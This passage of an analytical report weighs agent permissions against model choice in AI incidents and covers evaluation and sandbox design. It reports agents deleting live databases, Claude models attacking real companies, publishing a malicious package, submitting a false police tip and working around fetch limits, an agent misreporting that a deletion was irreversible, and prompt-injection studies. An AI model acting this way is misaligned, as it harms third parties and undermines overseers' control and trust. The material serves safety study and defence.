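Three studies from autumn 2026 varied both the model and the permissions. Together they come fairly close to the crossed experiment, but none tested the strongest current models with permissions copied from a real company.

*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) tested five small models on 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. In each scenario, the agent read material in which an attacker had planted an instruction. Hagverdiyev saved the agent's next request and submitted it unchanged to the service four times, once with a broad credential and three times with credentials limited to the task. Reusing the same request removes chance differences in what the model asks for. Harmful requests succeeded in 8.9% to 37.8% of cases with the broad credential, depending on the model, and in none with the limited credentials.

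The models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks, but only 1,649 succeeded even with the broad credential, so the limited credentials prevented those 1,649 harmful actions. No harmful actions succeeded with the limited credentials. Hagverdiyev acknowledges that this was expected, because those credentials excluded every action that counted as harmful.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) studied agents doing ordinary work in a simulated environment without an attacker. In half the runs, the agent gained access to a tool that could do something the operator had not authorised, such as deleting messages, although the agent could always finish its work without it. The researchers also varied whether the agent could still see the operator's rules, because long-running agents can lose such rules when they summarise their history.

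| | Tool unavailable | Tool available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules visible | 0% | 9.3% |
| Rules left out | 0% | 55.0% |

The interaction between the tool and the missing rules is 45.7 points. The tool contributes 32.2 points by Shapley value, and the missing rules contribute 22.8. Urgency in the prompt added only 3.2 points on average. The models differed greatly, but only when they had the permission. With the tool available and the rules missing, violations ranged from 38% of runs for GLM-5.3 Flash to 83% for MiniMax M2.7.

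Kaya and colleagues' study is the closest to real accidents. Four small models did maintenance and reporting tasks for an imaginary shop, using either each database's default account or a least-privilege account. For nearly every system, the least-privilege account was based on the vendor's documentation. In pooled results from the eight systems that have accounts, the least-privilege account reduced permanent loss of protected rows from 9.4% of runs to 2.5%.

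That reduction depends on how severity is weighed. More than half of the runs that lost data under default permissions lost only a backup copy, often because the user had asked the agent to remove everything not on a list and the list left out the backup. When only losses of original records are counted, the pooled rate fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, and nearly all of that drop came from two systems, Valkey and Kafka. On PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the rate was 4.9% with either account.

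The narrower PostgreSQL account could not drop or empty a table, but it could still delete rows. When agents trying to free disk space had a command refused, they sometimes deleted rows from the same table instead. About half of PostgreSQL's losses of original records came from a different task, summarising support notes, which needs only read access. One of the notes contained a planted instruction. The account had the minimum permissions for the application as a whole, which is more than individual tasks need, so Kaya and colleagues' results probably understate what task-specific permissions could prevent.

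The following table compares two models from each study and applies the Shapley value to the results. The first rate in each pair is for the model that did less harm.

| Study and models | Narrow permissions | Broad permissions | Permissions' contribution | Model's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagverdiyev: Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0%, 0% | 8.9%, 37.8% | 23.4 points | 14.5 points |
| Ying and colleagues: GLM-5.3 Flash, MiniMax M2.7, rules left out | 0%, 0% | 38.3%, 83.3% | 60.8 points | 22.5 points |
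| Kaya and colleagues: lowest-loss and highest-loss models | about 0.7%, 6.6% | 3.0%, 16.8% | about 6 points | about 10 points |

(The narrow rates in the last row are estimates from published ranges. They assume that the same two models had the lowest and highest losses throughout, and the broad rates include one system that has no accounts to restrict.)

Permissions contribute more in the first two rows partly because of the experiments' design. When narrow permissions make the harm impossible, the Shapley value always gives permissions at least half of the increase. In Kaya and colleagues' study, the narrower accounts still allowed a lot of damage, and the model seems to have contributed more. The permissions' share therefore depends heavily on whether the tasks require dangerous permissions.

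Experiments that vary only one factor answer narrower questions. ToolPrivBench varies the model, so it can rank models with a given set of tools but can't show whether their differences would matter with fewer tools. Wu and colleagues varied the permissions instead, running 95 skills before and after adding conditions on the skills' actions. All 95 showed over-privileged behaviour before the change, and 13 did afterwards. This is good evidence that the restrictions work on such skills, but it doesn't show that permissions matter more than the choice of model.

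### Accidents, attacks and deliberate harm

The crossed experiment can produce different results depending on whether the harmful action is an accident, misuse by an attacker or a deliberate act by the model, so it is worth running separately for each.

An accident happens when an agent makes a mistake while trying to do its task, so removing a permission helps only if the agent's likely mistakes would involve using it. Agents on PostgreSQL did much of their damage by deleting rows, so removing their permission to drop tables saved the backup but few original records.

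An attacker, by contrast, chooses the action and will use the most valuable permission, so even a permission the agent would never misuse by itself can matter a great deal. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 25 would succeed at least once about 90% of the time against Qwen3 4B, the most resistant model in Hagverdiyev's study, and almost always against Llama 3.1 8B. The gap between the models would shrink from 29 points to about 10, while the limited credential would still block every attempt. Real attempts are not independent, since some tricks fail every time, but a more resistant model probably offers less protection against a persistent attacker than the success rate for single attempts suggests. Limited credentials, however, can't stop misuse of an action the task allows, such as paying a legitimate bill twice.

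A model does deliberate harm when it takes an action that it has the information to recognise as harmful. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) tests for this by giving an agent a simulated mailbox, where it learns of a threat to its assigned goal. The agent can protect the goal with a harmful action, take a harmless one instead, or decline the task. The harmful action requires an identifier that appears only in the messages explaining the harm, so the agent must open them before it can take that action. This makes an innocent mistake less likely, but it doesn't prove what the model understood.

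A model acting deliberately may look for ways around its restrictions, so the authority it can reach matters more than its list of permissions. Kaya and colleagues' study gives some idea of how models differ in this respect. Qwen3.5-9B saw a planted password in 70 runs and used it in 20, while Gemma-4-12B saw it in 34 and used it in 4. In most of these runs, the model was trying to finish an assigned job after a refusal, not to cause harm, but a model with a harmful aim could take the same route.

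### Disputes over real incidents

A real incident shows the outcome of one run in one of the four conditions, usually a fairly strong model with broad permissions. People who argue about its cause are guessing what would have happened in the other three. The effect of changing the permissions is much easier to guess than the effect of changing the model. A read-only account cannot delete anything from a database, but finding out whether another model would have attempted the deletion requires repeating the task many times. Incident reviewers may blame permissions more confidently than models simply because that claim is easier to establish.

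Amazon's 13-hour outage led to a dispute over how much the AI agent's involvement mattered. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, reports that engineers had allowed the coding agent Kiro to make changes to a customer system in December 2025, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon identifies the service as AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending. The company blamed access controls. According to The Decoder, it also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with them. Gizmodo objected that although a person could have made the same error, an AI agent made this one.

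Gizmodo's objection is right about this incident, but we can't tell whether people or agents make such errors more often unless Amazon publishes error rates for both with the same role. A narrower role would not have helped if Kiro's task required permission to replace parts of the environment, but Amazon's remedy, mandatory peer review for production access, could help even in that case. Another model might have repaired the environment without deleting it, but no published test shows how likely that was.

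In July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and that Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes. Lemkin blamed the agent for ignoring orders. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible". He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

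Both changes restrict what the agent can do, whichever model it uses. The agent could not have deleted the data if it had been unable to reach the live database. A model that reliably obeyed the freeze would also have prevented the loss, so Lemkin's complaint is fair too, but the freeze was an instruction that the database didn't enforce.

The agent told Lemkin that it had panicked and that the deletion could not be undone. Lemkin recovered the data, so the second statement was false. An agent's explanation is weak evidence about why it acted. In at least 20% of the runs that caused damage in Kaya and colleagues' study, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, mostly because it ran out of turns.

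The dispute over PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, involved more parties. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it found that a credential didn't match. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that the agent then deleted the storage volume containing the company's live database and backups. The founder, Jeremy Crane, blamed the agent for acting on its own initiative and the hosting company, Railway, for carrying out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions, but acknowledged that the part of Railway's interface the agent used lacked a safeguard.

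Railway's account supports parts of both stories. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the agent found the token on the user's machine, and that the token covered everything in the account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but its setup process made it easiest to create a broad one. A token limited to an unrelated project or to the test environment would have prevented the deletion. A token for the live project might not have, since Railway's project tokens limit where their holder can act, and Abdelwahab doesn't mention a limit on deleting things there.

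A more cautious model might have stopped when the credentials didn't match, or might not have used a token it happened to find. Qwen and Gemma used the planted password at different rates, which suggests that the choice of model can matter, though both models are much smaller than Claude Opus 4.6 and there were few runs.

Railway recovered the data and now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that users can undo them. The delay makes the same mistake far less severe without changing the model or its permissions. Cassandra's snapshots had the same effect in Kaya and colleagues' study, where agents with default permissions destroyed protected rows in 14.4% of runs and all the losses were reversible.

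Some tasks require the dangerous permission. Kaya and colleagues describe a February 2026 case in which an agent moving infrastructure for DataTalks.Club relied on an out-of-date record of what existed and destroyed the live database along with its automatic snapshots. Amazon's support staff recovered the data from an internal snapshot a day later. An agent doing that job probably needs to remove some infrastructure, so narrower permissions would have to distinguish the live database from everything else.

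Chen and colleagues distinguish when a failure becomes visible from when someone created the conditions for it. At PocketOS, the failure became visible when the agent sent the deletion request, but by then someone had created the broad token and Railway had built an interface that deleted data immediately. The request, the token and the interface were all causes of the loss, and changing any of them might have prevented or reduced it.

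Legal or managerial responsibility is a separate question from how much the model and its permissions each contribute to an incident. In *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026), Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio argues that the organisation that switches an agent on is responsible for what it does. A company could accept this and still need to know whether a different model or an access token with narrower permissions would do more to prevent the next incident.

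Public incidents can't show how often broad access leads to harm, because harmless runs seldom become news. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a team whose coding agents could run commands without approval and reach live databases. Two of the agents deleted tables in those databases, but the tables were temporary ones that the developers had created and planned to rebuild, so the company lost nothing. The agents' access resembled that in the PocketOS case. An estimate of how often such access leads to harm would have to include runs like this one as well as those that destroyed a company's data.

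## Choosing permissions for dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures a model together with the permissions the tester gives it, and those permissions can determine the score. Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new model could permanently destroy a company's customer records. It copies the reporting agent's database, adds a backup, asks the model to destroy the records and counts the attempts that succeed. The model will score 0% if it has a read-only account, however skilled it is. A far less skilled model might score 90% if it has the administrator's password and a single command that wipes the whole server.

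A model succeeds in this kind of evaluation by doing the dangerous thing, so evaluators worry that a weak setup will make a dangerous model look harmless. To bring out the most a model can do, they improve the prompt, allow more attempts and supply better tools. They call this elicitation. Safeguards can hide ability too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company runs these tests without the filters and monitoring that ship with its released models, because it wants to measure the underlying model. A missing permission can hide an ability just as well as a bad prompt can, so choosing permissions is part of elicitation.

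### Minimal, intended and broad permissions

A tester can give the model the minimal permissions for the task, the permissions of the intended deployment, or deliberately broad ones.

"Minimal" permissions here are the fewest needed for the dangerous task, not for the agent's ordinary job. Writing the sales report requires read access to a few tables, while destroying the customer records requires permission to delete them and their backup.

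| Permissions in the test | If the model succeeds | If the model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal for the dangerous task | It can probably do the same wherever it has at least these permissions | It might still succeed by a route that needs more access |
| Those of the intended deployment | The deployment is dangerous as planned | The deployment looks safe until its permissions change |
| Deliberately broad | Some deployment could be dangerous, perhaps only one with the same shortcut | It probably can't succeed with narrower permissions either |

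The table follows from one assumption. Let s(P) be the highest success rate that an agent could reach with permissions P. An agent with a larger set Q can always act as if it had only P, so:

P ⊆ Q ⇒ s(P) ≤ s(Q)

An agent that succeeds with one set of permissions would therefore also succeed if given more, and an agent that fails would also fail if given fewer. The most informative results are success with minimal permissions and failure with broad ones. Measured success rates can depart from this pattern by chance or because a long list of tools may distract an agent. If a model does worse with broad permissions than with minimal ones, the higher rate is the better estimate of its ability, and the tester should look for a problem with the broad setup.

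Tests with minimal permissions mislead by hiding what an agent can do. Sharkey and colleagues describe a model that relies on an online calculator. If a tester switched off its web access, the test would correctly show that the model can't add by itself, but nearly any agent built on it could. Similarly, a model that can't break into one machine might find that machine's password on a second machine, if the test included a second machine.

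Broad permissions can lead to the opposite error, in which testers credit the model with something the environment supplied. If a tester leaves a backup password in a settings file, a success may show only that the model can read a file. That result is still useful, since real companies leave passwords in files too, but testers would be wrong to report it as skill at breaking into databases.

The intended permissions are the most relevant to a decision about a particular deployment, and a company adopting an agent can test them by copying the accounts it plans to use. A laboratory can do the same for its own products, where it controls the permissions, but usually not for a general-purpose model, because thousands of customers will connect the model to different accounts. For such a model, the laboratory would probably learn more from one test with minimal permissions and another with broad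 ones.

A test of the intended deployment should also include the deployment's safeguards, so that it measures what the product lets through. In September 2026, Anthropic checked how its safeguards would have handled three incidents from evaluations that had run without them. The classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked all three. The classifiers that limit autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two. A test without safeguards measures what a user could get from the model if the safeguards failed.

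### Access that the testers did not know about

In all three incidents, the models had internet access, a permission nobody meant to give them. Each evaluation was a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to the prompt, the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that built the tests.

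In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target. It then found a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional one, attacked it, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application before concluding the company was real and stopping. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it.

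Anthropic described the methods as basic, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no use of complex vulnerabilities. Open internet access can distort a score because the designers of a challenge choose how hard their target is, but a model that can search thousands of machines needs to find only one that is badly protected. Even if Claude had found a flag this way, the result would not have measured its ability to break into the designers' target.

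In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed. By September, after learning more, it had concluded that the models were also at fault because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing the task. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both conclusions can be true, as in the dispute over Amazon's outage.

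To compare models under the same conditions, Anthropic built a simulated challenge that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The models took these actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the rates to real systems.

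The models' behaviour also depended on what they had learned about their permissions. Anthropic restarted the original runs from chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. When it added clues that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour until the evidence that it was on the real internet became unambiguous. A tester therefore needs to record both what the system allowed and what the prompt told the agent it was allowed to do, since the two can differ.

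Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a capture-the-flag test in which Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%), affecting real people and organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had deliberately given the model internet access. This was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, but AISI has since ended the practice.

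The 21% and 80% figures are both for Mythos 5, and neither measures how often it goes out of bounds in general. One difference is that Anthropic's simulated challenge had no permitted solution, so a model could only give up or break the rules. A third figure is lower still, at six harmful runs out of the 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed, but it covers many models and includes any run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did.

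Working out afterwards which runs had internet access was difficult. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts, one of which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and a first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review. Testing the connection before each evaluation and storing the result with the score would have been much easier.

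Unplanned access doesn't seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, reports that monitors found various sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a compromise of outside systems. The company has since added a classifier that blocks a model's action and alerts a person if the model unexpectedly gets internet access. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models had also broken out of a properly isolated test environment, so even an accurate list of permissions may not cover everything a capable model can reach.

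### What Claude did on live websites

Tests that give the agent web access because the task needs it have also produced problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude should not have taken. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

| What Claude did | Access that made it possible |
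|---|---|
| Ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw | A live connection to the server |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | Web access that allowed sending as well as reading |
| Reached data behind a token or a fee | Web access, with a gap in the restriction |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching pages | A fetching tool whose limits had a gap |

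Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and called the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the organisations, but Fortune reported that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam.

The false tip shows how a coarse unit can hide excess permission. An agent that has to look something up needs to read web pages, but in most systems "web access" also covers filling in forms, creating accounts and sending data, which the task may not need. As with the administrator's password, the tester can see the excess only by listing these operations separately.

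The other three kinds of action would be harder to anticipate from a list of what the environment grants. The list would correctly include the fetching tool's limits and the data's token requirement, but the agent got past these anyway. These actions are part of the agent's reachable authority, and they also depend on the model, since a less capable or more cautious one with the same connection might have stopped at the restriction.

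Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports the change. The suspension protects outsiders from the tests, and it seems right given that one of these incidents led to a police force receiving a false tip. But it also moves the evaluations towards minimal permissions, while many of the agents that people build on Claude will have internet access. If a model's score on a task falls after October 2026, the loss of access may explain part of the fall. Scores from before and after the suspension are comparable only for tasks that never used the internet.

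A simulated web would restore some of the missing access, but a model may act differently if it suspects that the web is simulated. Anthropic's incidents show that a model can suspect this even on the real internet. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks. For now, Anthropic and AISI have both moved towards less access, which makes it more important for them to state what their tests can't detect.

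### Testing at more than one level

The following procedure is a smaller version of the crossed experiment, with one model and several sets of permissions.

1. List everything the test environment grants: tools, accounts, credentials, readable files and network connections. Try each one from inside the environment, including those that should fail. Anthropic named careful checking of every route to the internet as a measure that could have helped to prevent its incidents.
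2. Mark which permissions the dangerous task needs. Have a person or a script complete the task with only those, to confirm that a solution exists.
3. Run the model with at least two sets of permissions. Minimal and broad are the best pair if there is money for only two, and the intended set should be included if somebody knows what it is.
4. Keep the prompt and the number of attempts the same, apart from the description of the agent's access. That description should be true, and should name the systems that are in scope. Anthropic thinks it likely that Claude would not have gone online in the July incidents if its prompts had done so.
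5. For each success, record which permissions the agent used. If one of them looks like a shortcut, remove it and run the task again.
6. Publish the list of permissions with the score, along with what the prompt told the agent about them and which safeguards were off.
7. Test again when a deployment gets permissions that the evaluation did not cover.

Suppose the test of destroying customer records gives these invented results:

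| Permissions | Successes in 50 runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Intended: the reporting agent's read-only account | 0 | 0% |
| Minimal: may delete the records and the backup | 20 | 40% |
| Broad: administrator's password, shell and backup server | 35 | 70% |

The 0% result needs no statistical analysis, as long as a script also fails to delete a record from the read-only account and the agent can't reach any other credential. The 40% result is the most useful for judging the model, because the model had to plan and carry out the deletions without help.

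Interpreting the 70% requires the record from step 5. Suppose that in 15 of the 35 successes the agent used only its permission to delete records and backups, in 12 it used the command that wipes the server, and in 8 it used a password it found in a settings file. Then 20 of the 35 successes relied on a command or password that a given deployment may not contain.

The same record gives a rough prediction for a deployment that nobody has tested. If D is the set of permissions in that deployment and Uᵣ is the set that the agent used in run r, then:

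predicted rate = (successful runs with Uᵣ ⊆ D) / (all runs)

For a deployment that allows deletions and the wipe command but has no password in a file, the predicted rate is (15 + 12) / 50, or 54%. For one that allows only deletions, the predicted rate is 15 / 50, or 30%, and the measured rate was 40%. The prediction will tend to be too low, because an agent that wiped the server might have deleted the records one by one if it had no quicker way. But the ten-point gap here could also be chance, since a rate of 30% over 50 runs has a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 44%.

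The record also helps decide when step 7 applies. If the model failed reliably with a broad set of permissions, a deployment can gain any permission in that set without another test. If the model succeeded, the tester can check whether the new permission completes one of the recorded routes. A permission that no test included always requires a new test. For example, if the reporting agent's engineer connects it to an email server, none of the three results above shows what it could do by email. These comparisons should use reachable authority, because a deployment's own list of permissions may leave out the password in the settings file.

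A new model also requires a new test, even if no permission has changed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. The most important tests to repeat are those in which the earlier model failed at the task despite having broad permissions, because an evaluator may have relied on that failure to approve many different deployments.

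### What a published score should include

METR's reports are a useful example of disclosing how an assessment was made. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) lists the evidence it relied on: scores on 212 benchmarks supplied by Anthropic, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic staff member, and background information on earlier models. METR also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model, with the model's reasoning visible. According to the summary, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version.

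These details about the evaluator's access let a reader judge how thoroughly METR could investigate. To apply a score to a deployment, a reader also needs to know what the agent could access. For the invented test, a short description would be enough: "The model had a database account that could delete rows in the customer table and its backup. It had no shell, and attempts to connect to outside addresses from the test machine failed. The prompt named the database as the only system in scope, safeguards were off, and the model succeeded in 20 of 50 runs."

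Evaluators may have reasons to withhold some of this information. Anthropic gave fewer details about the October cases than it normally would, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected organisations' systems. An evaluator can usually describe the kinds of permission a test granted without naming a vulnerable system or explaining how the model succeeded. If that is too sensitive, the evaluator can state whether the permissions were broader or narrower than those of the planned deployment, which is the comparison readers most need.

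### METR's review and the assumption of limited capabilities

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised the rating because of the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but wanted the rating to reflect the uncertainty.

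On 20 October, METR published a review of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the text, but did neither.

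A judgement that a model's capabilities are limited can mean that the model fails whatever access it has, or that it has failed with the access it has had so far. In the invented test, the model never destroys the records when it uses the reporting account, and someone could fairly say that its capability to do so in that deployment is limited. After one change to its credentials, it succeeds 70% of the time. Only failures with broad permissions can support the first claim, which is the one a company would need in order to widen its agents' access without reconsidering the risk.

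The choice of permissions matters especially for the claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. An agent that can switch off logging, as a few of the Lambda applications could, needs much less skill to go unnoticed than one whose every command goes to a log it can't alter. A test of covert ability should therefore state whether the agent could change the records of its own actions.

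The judgement also assumes that agents have the permissions the company thinks they have. That assumption was false in Anthropic's evaluations for months without anyone noticing, and it can fail in ordinary work too. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights a case that the company disclosed in its report, in which unmonitored and unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

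Stix and colleagues give a reason for evaluations to include permissions that agents could obtain as well as those they already hold. They define a "state of vulnerability" as a situation in which advanced AI systems have enough capabilities, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong, or could acquire them on their own. By this definition, a company could reach that state by widening its agents' permissions without changing its models.

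Limited capabilities may also soon stop being a reason for confidence. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. As models improve, a conclusion based on what they can't do will depend more and more on restrictions on their accounts, and the evaluator will need a list of the accounts' permissions to check it.

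## Limiting permissions in sandboxes and deployments

An engineer who narrows an agent's permissions has two things to get right. The agent must not be able to regain what the engineer removed, and it must still be able to do its job. For the reporting agent, which started with the database administrator's password, the procedure would be:

1. Give the agent an account of its own. If it logs in as an employee, it has all of that employee's permissions, and the log can't show which of the two did what.
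2. Start the account with no permissions. Trimming the administrator's account instead would leave in place anything the engineer forgot to remove.
3. Grant what the current task needs, using trial runs and the removal test to find out what that is. For the March report, the agent needs to read three tables.
4. Make each grant expire when the task ends. In January the agent gets the archive table for one run.
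5. Enforce the limits in the database, the operating system or a program between the agent and its tools, rather than in the prompt.
6. First run the agent on a copy of the database in a mode that records what the limits would block but lets it through. Correct the list, then start blocking.
7. Attempt the forbidden operations from inside the agent's environment, to confirm that they fail.
8. Keep recording denials, and measure the excess and the reachable authority again whenever the task, the tools or the model changes.

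For the first step, Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents identity access and tool binding* (2026) recommends giving the agent a managed identity, an account that the platform issues to the agent itself, and limiting its access based on its role. A separate account makes the agent's actions traceable, but it can still have far too many permissions, as the default accounts on Google's Vertex AI did.

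It is easy to forget to make permissions expire, because nothing fails if they don't. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorising each call from keeping to least privilege over the whole life of a grant. If the reporting agent keeps the archive access it needed only in January, every later call passes its check, but the agent has an excess permission from February onwards. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) adds that a call can be permitted even when the evidence behind it is out of date. Permission given on Monday to delete a list of duplicate records may be wrong by Wednesday if somebody has corrected the records since.

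Models often misjudge authority, so the fifth step is to have the software running the agent enforce every denial that a program can check, as Siu and colleagues recommend. The model then judges only the rest. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks for building agents and found that, by default, they control which tools an agent has but don't authorise each call. An agent with a general query tool could therefore query the salaries table as easily as the orders table.

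### Checking that a restriction holds

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents in restricted sandboxes, probing each one before the agent started. Some probes attempted a forbidden operation directly. Others tried to get around the restriction, for instance by starting a second program, and a third group checked that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the sandbox and built a new one. For the reporting agent, a script could try to delete a row, read the salaries table and change the account's own permissions, and then read the orders table. The last check matters because an account that can't connect to the database would pass the others.

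Davidovich and colleagues' strictest sandbox ran the agent as an ordinary user who could not become an administrator. Most of the file system was read-only, and network traffic went through a proxy that allowed about 205 internet domains. In its work on sandboxing for Claude Code, Anthropic has argued that a sandbox needs to restrict both files and the network, because a compromised agent can use one to escape limits on the other. Davidovich and colleagues' file restrictions stopped agents from changing files but not from reading them, so a similar sandbox would still let the reporting agent find a password in a settings file.

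A recorded denial can mean that the agent overstepped or that the list of permissions is too short, and only someone who knows the task can tell which. The number of denials also depends on how persistent the agent is. Davidovich and colleagues recorded an average of 10.5 network denials in runs that hit the network limit and 1.4 privilege denials in runs that hit the limit on administrator powers. The number of tasks with at least one denial is a better guide to where the list needs changes.

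### Official guidance

The international consensus on AI safety research reached in Singapore in 2026 recommends giving an agent only the access its current task requires and adjusting that access as the task changes. Under its division of responsibilities, developers should build in checks on tool access and tie permissions to the task rather than to a lasting identity. The organisation that deploys the agent should decide which actions need fresh authorisation, and the cloud platform should supply isolated environments. Developers can't do all of this themselves, because anyone can download an open-source agent and run it from an administrator's account.

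Governments have issued similar advice. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority asks developers to limit the tools available to each agent and to enforce those limits through authentication and authorisation. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology tells deployers not to let agents use administrator privileges, which would have ruled out the reporting agent's original password. As of July 2026, neither recommendation was enforceable.

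### Who should write the list of permissions

This guidance leaves open who decides what a task needs. In most companies, an administrator sets one limit for each role or department. Noyan compared this approach with a classifier, a small AI model that reads a task's description and predicts which of 15 permissions the task needs. Noyan used 500 synthetic office tasks to train the classifier and held out another 100 for testing. The baseline was an agent with all 15 permissions, weighted by severity.

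| Limits applied | Weighted permissions removed | Tasks that lost a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| Department limits | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both | 84.4% | 23% |

Department limits remove little because they have to allow everything the department does. The classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction. Adding the department limits to it gained 0.2 points, all of it from removing permissions that two tasks needed.

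The 23% failure rate is a serious problem. With 100 test tasks, its 95% interval runs from about 16% to 32%. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for companies should fail fewer than 10% of tasks in this way while keeping its grants at least 90% precise, and no configuration met both criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model working from six examples, failed only 11% of tasks in this way, but it left nearly twice as much excess weight as the classifier did at the same settings.

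Noyan's rules against dangerous pairs of permissions never took effect when the classifier was in place. When Noyan bypassed the classifier, the rules cut the weight of three departments' limits by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Only one of the 57 blocked tasks used both permissions in the pair. Noyan suggests blocking one permission only after an agent has used the other, but hasn't tested this.

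All of Noyan's tasks were harmless, and an attacker who could alter a task's description might get the classifier to grant more permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) reduces this risk for coding agents by predicting the permissions before the agent has read any repository text or tool output. The software running the agent then makes the prediction an upper limit for the whole task, including any sub-agents, so instructions planted in a repository arrive too late to widen it. The drawback is that an agent that hasn't been attacked can also need more permissions as it works.

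Alternatively, the agent's own model could write the list. Yan, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* with AuthBench, a benchmark of 120 realistic command-line tasks. A model reads the instruction, inspects the environment and lists the files that an agent may read, change or run. Frontier models often left out permissions the work required while granting others that were sensitive or never used. Making a model more cautious would reduce the excess permissions but cause it to leave out more of the necessary ones. Extra reasoning only made each model more consistent in its own tendency to grant too much or too little.

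Yan and colleagues got better permission lists by splitting the job into two steps. The model first simulates the task step by step and lists everything it might need, then checks how sensitive each entry is and whether the task justifies it. This raised success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that had granted too little, and it made attacks less successful on every model they tested. In Xu's experiment, models almost always picked a minimal grant from a list, so writing a list seems much harder than choosing from one.

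*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses a calculation in place of the model's judgement. Services such as Gmail already divide access into scopes, which are named permissions that each cover a set of operations. MiniScope starts with no access.

1. The agent submits a plan that lists the tool calls it wants to make.
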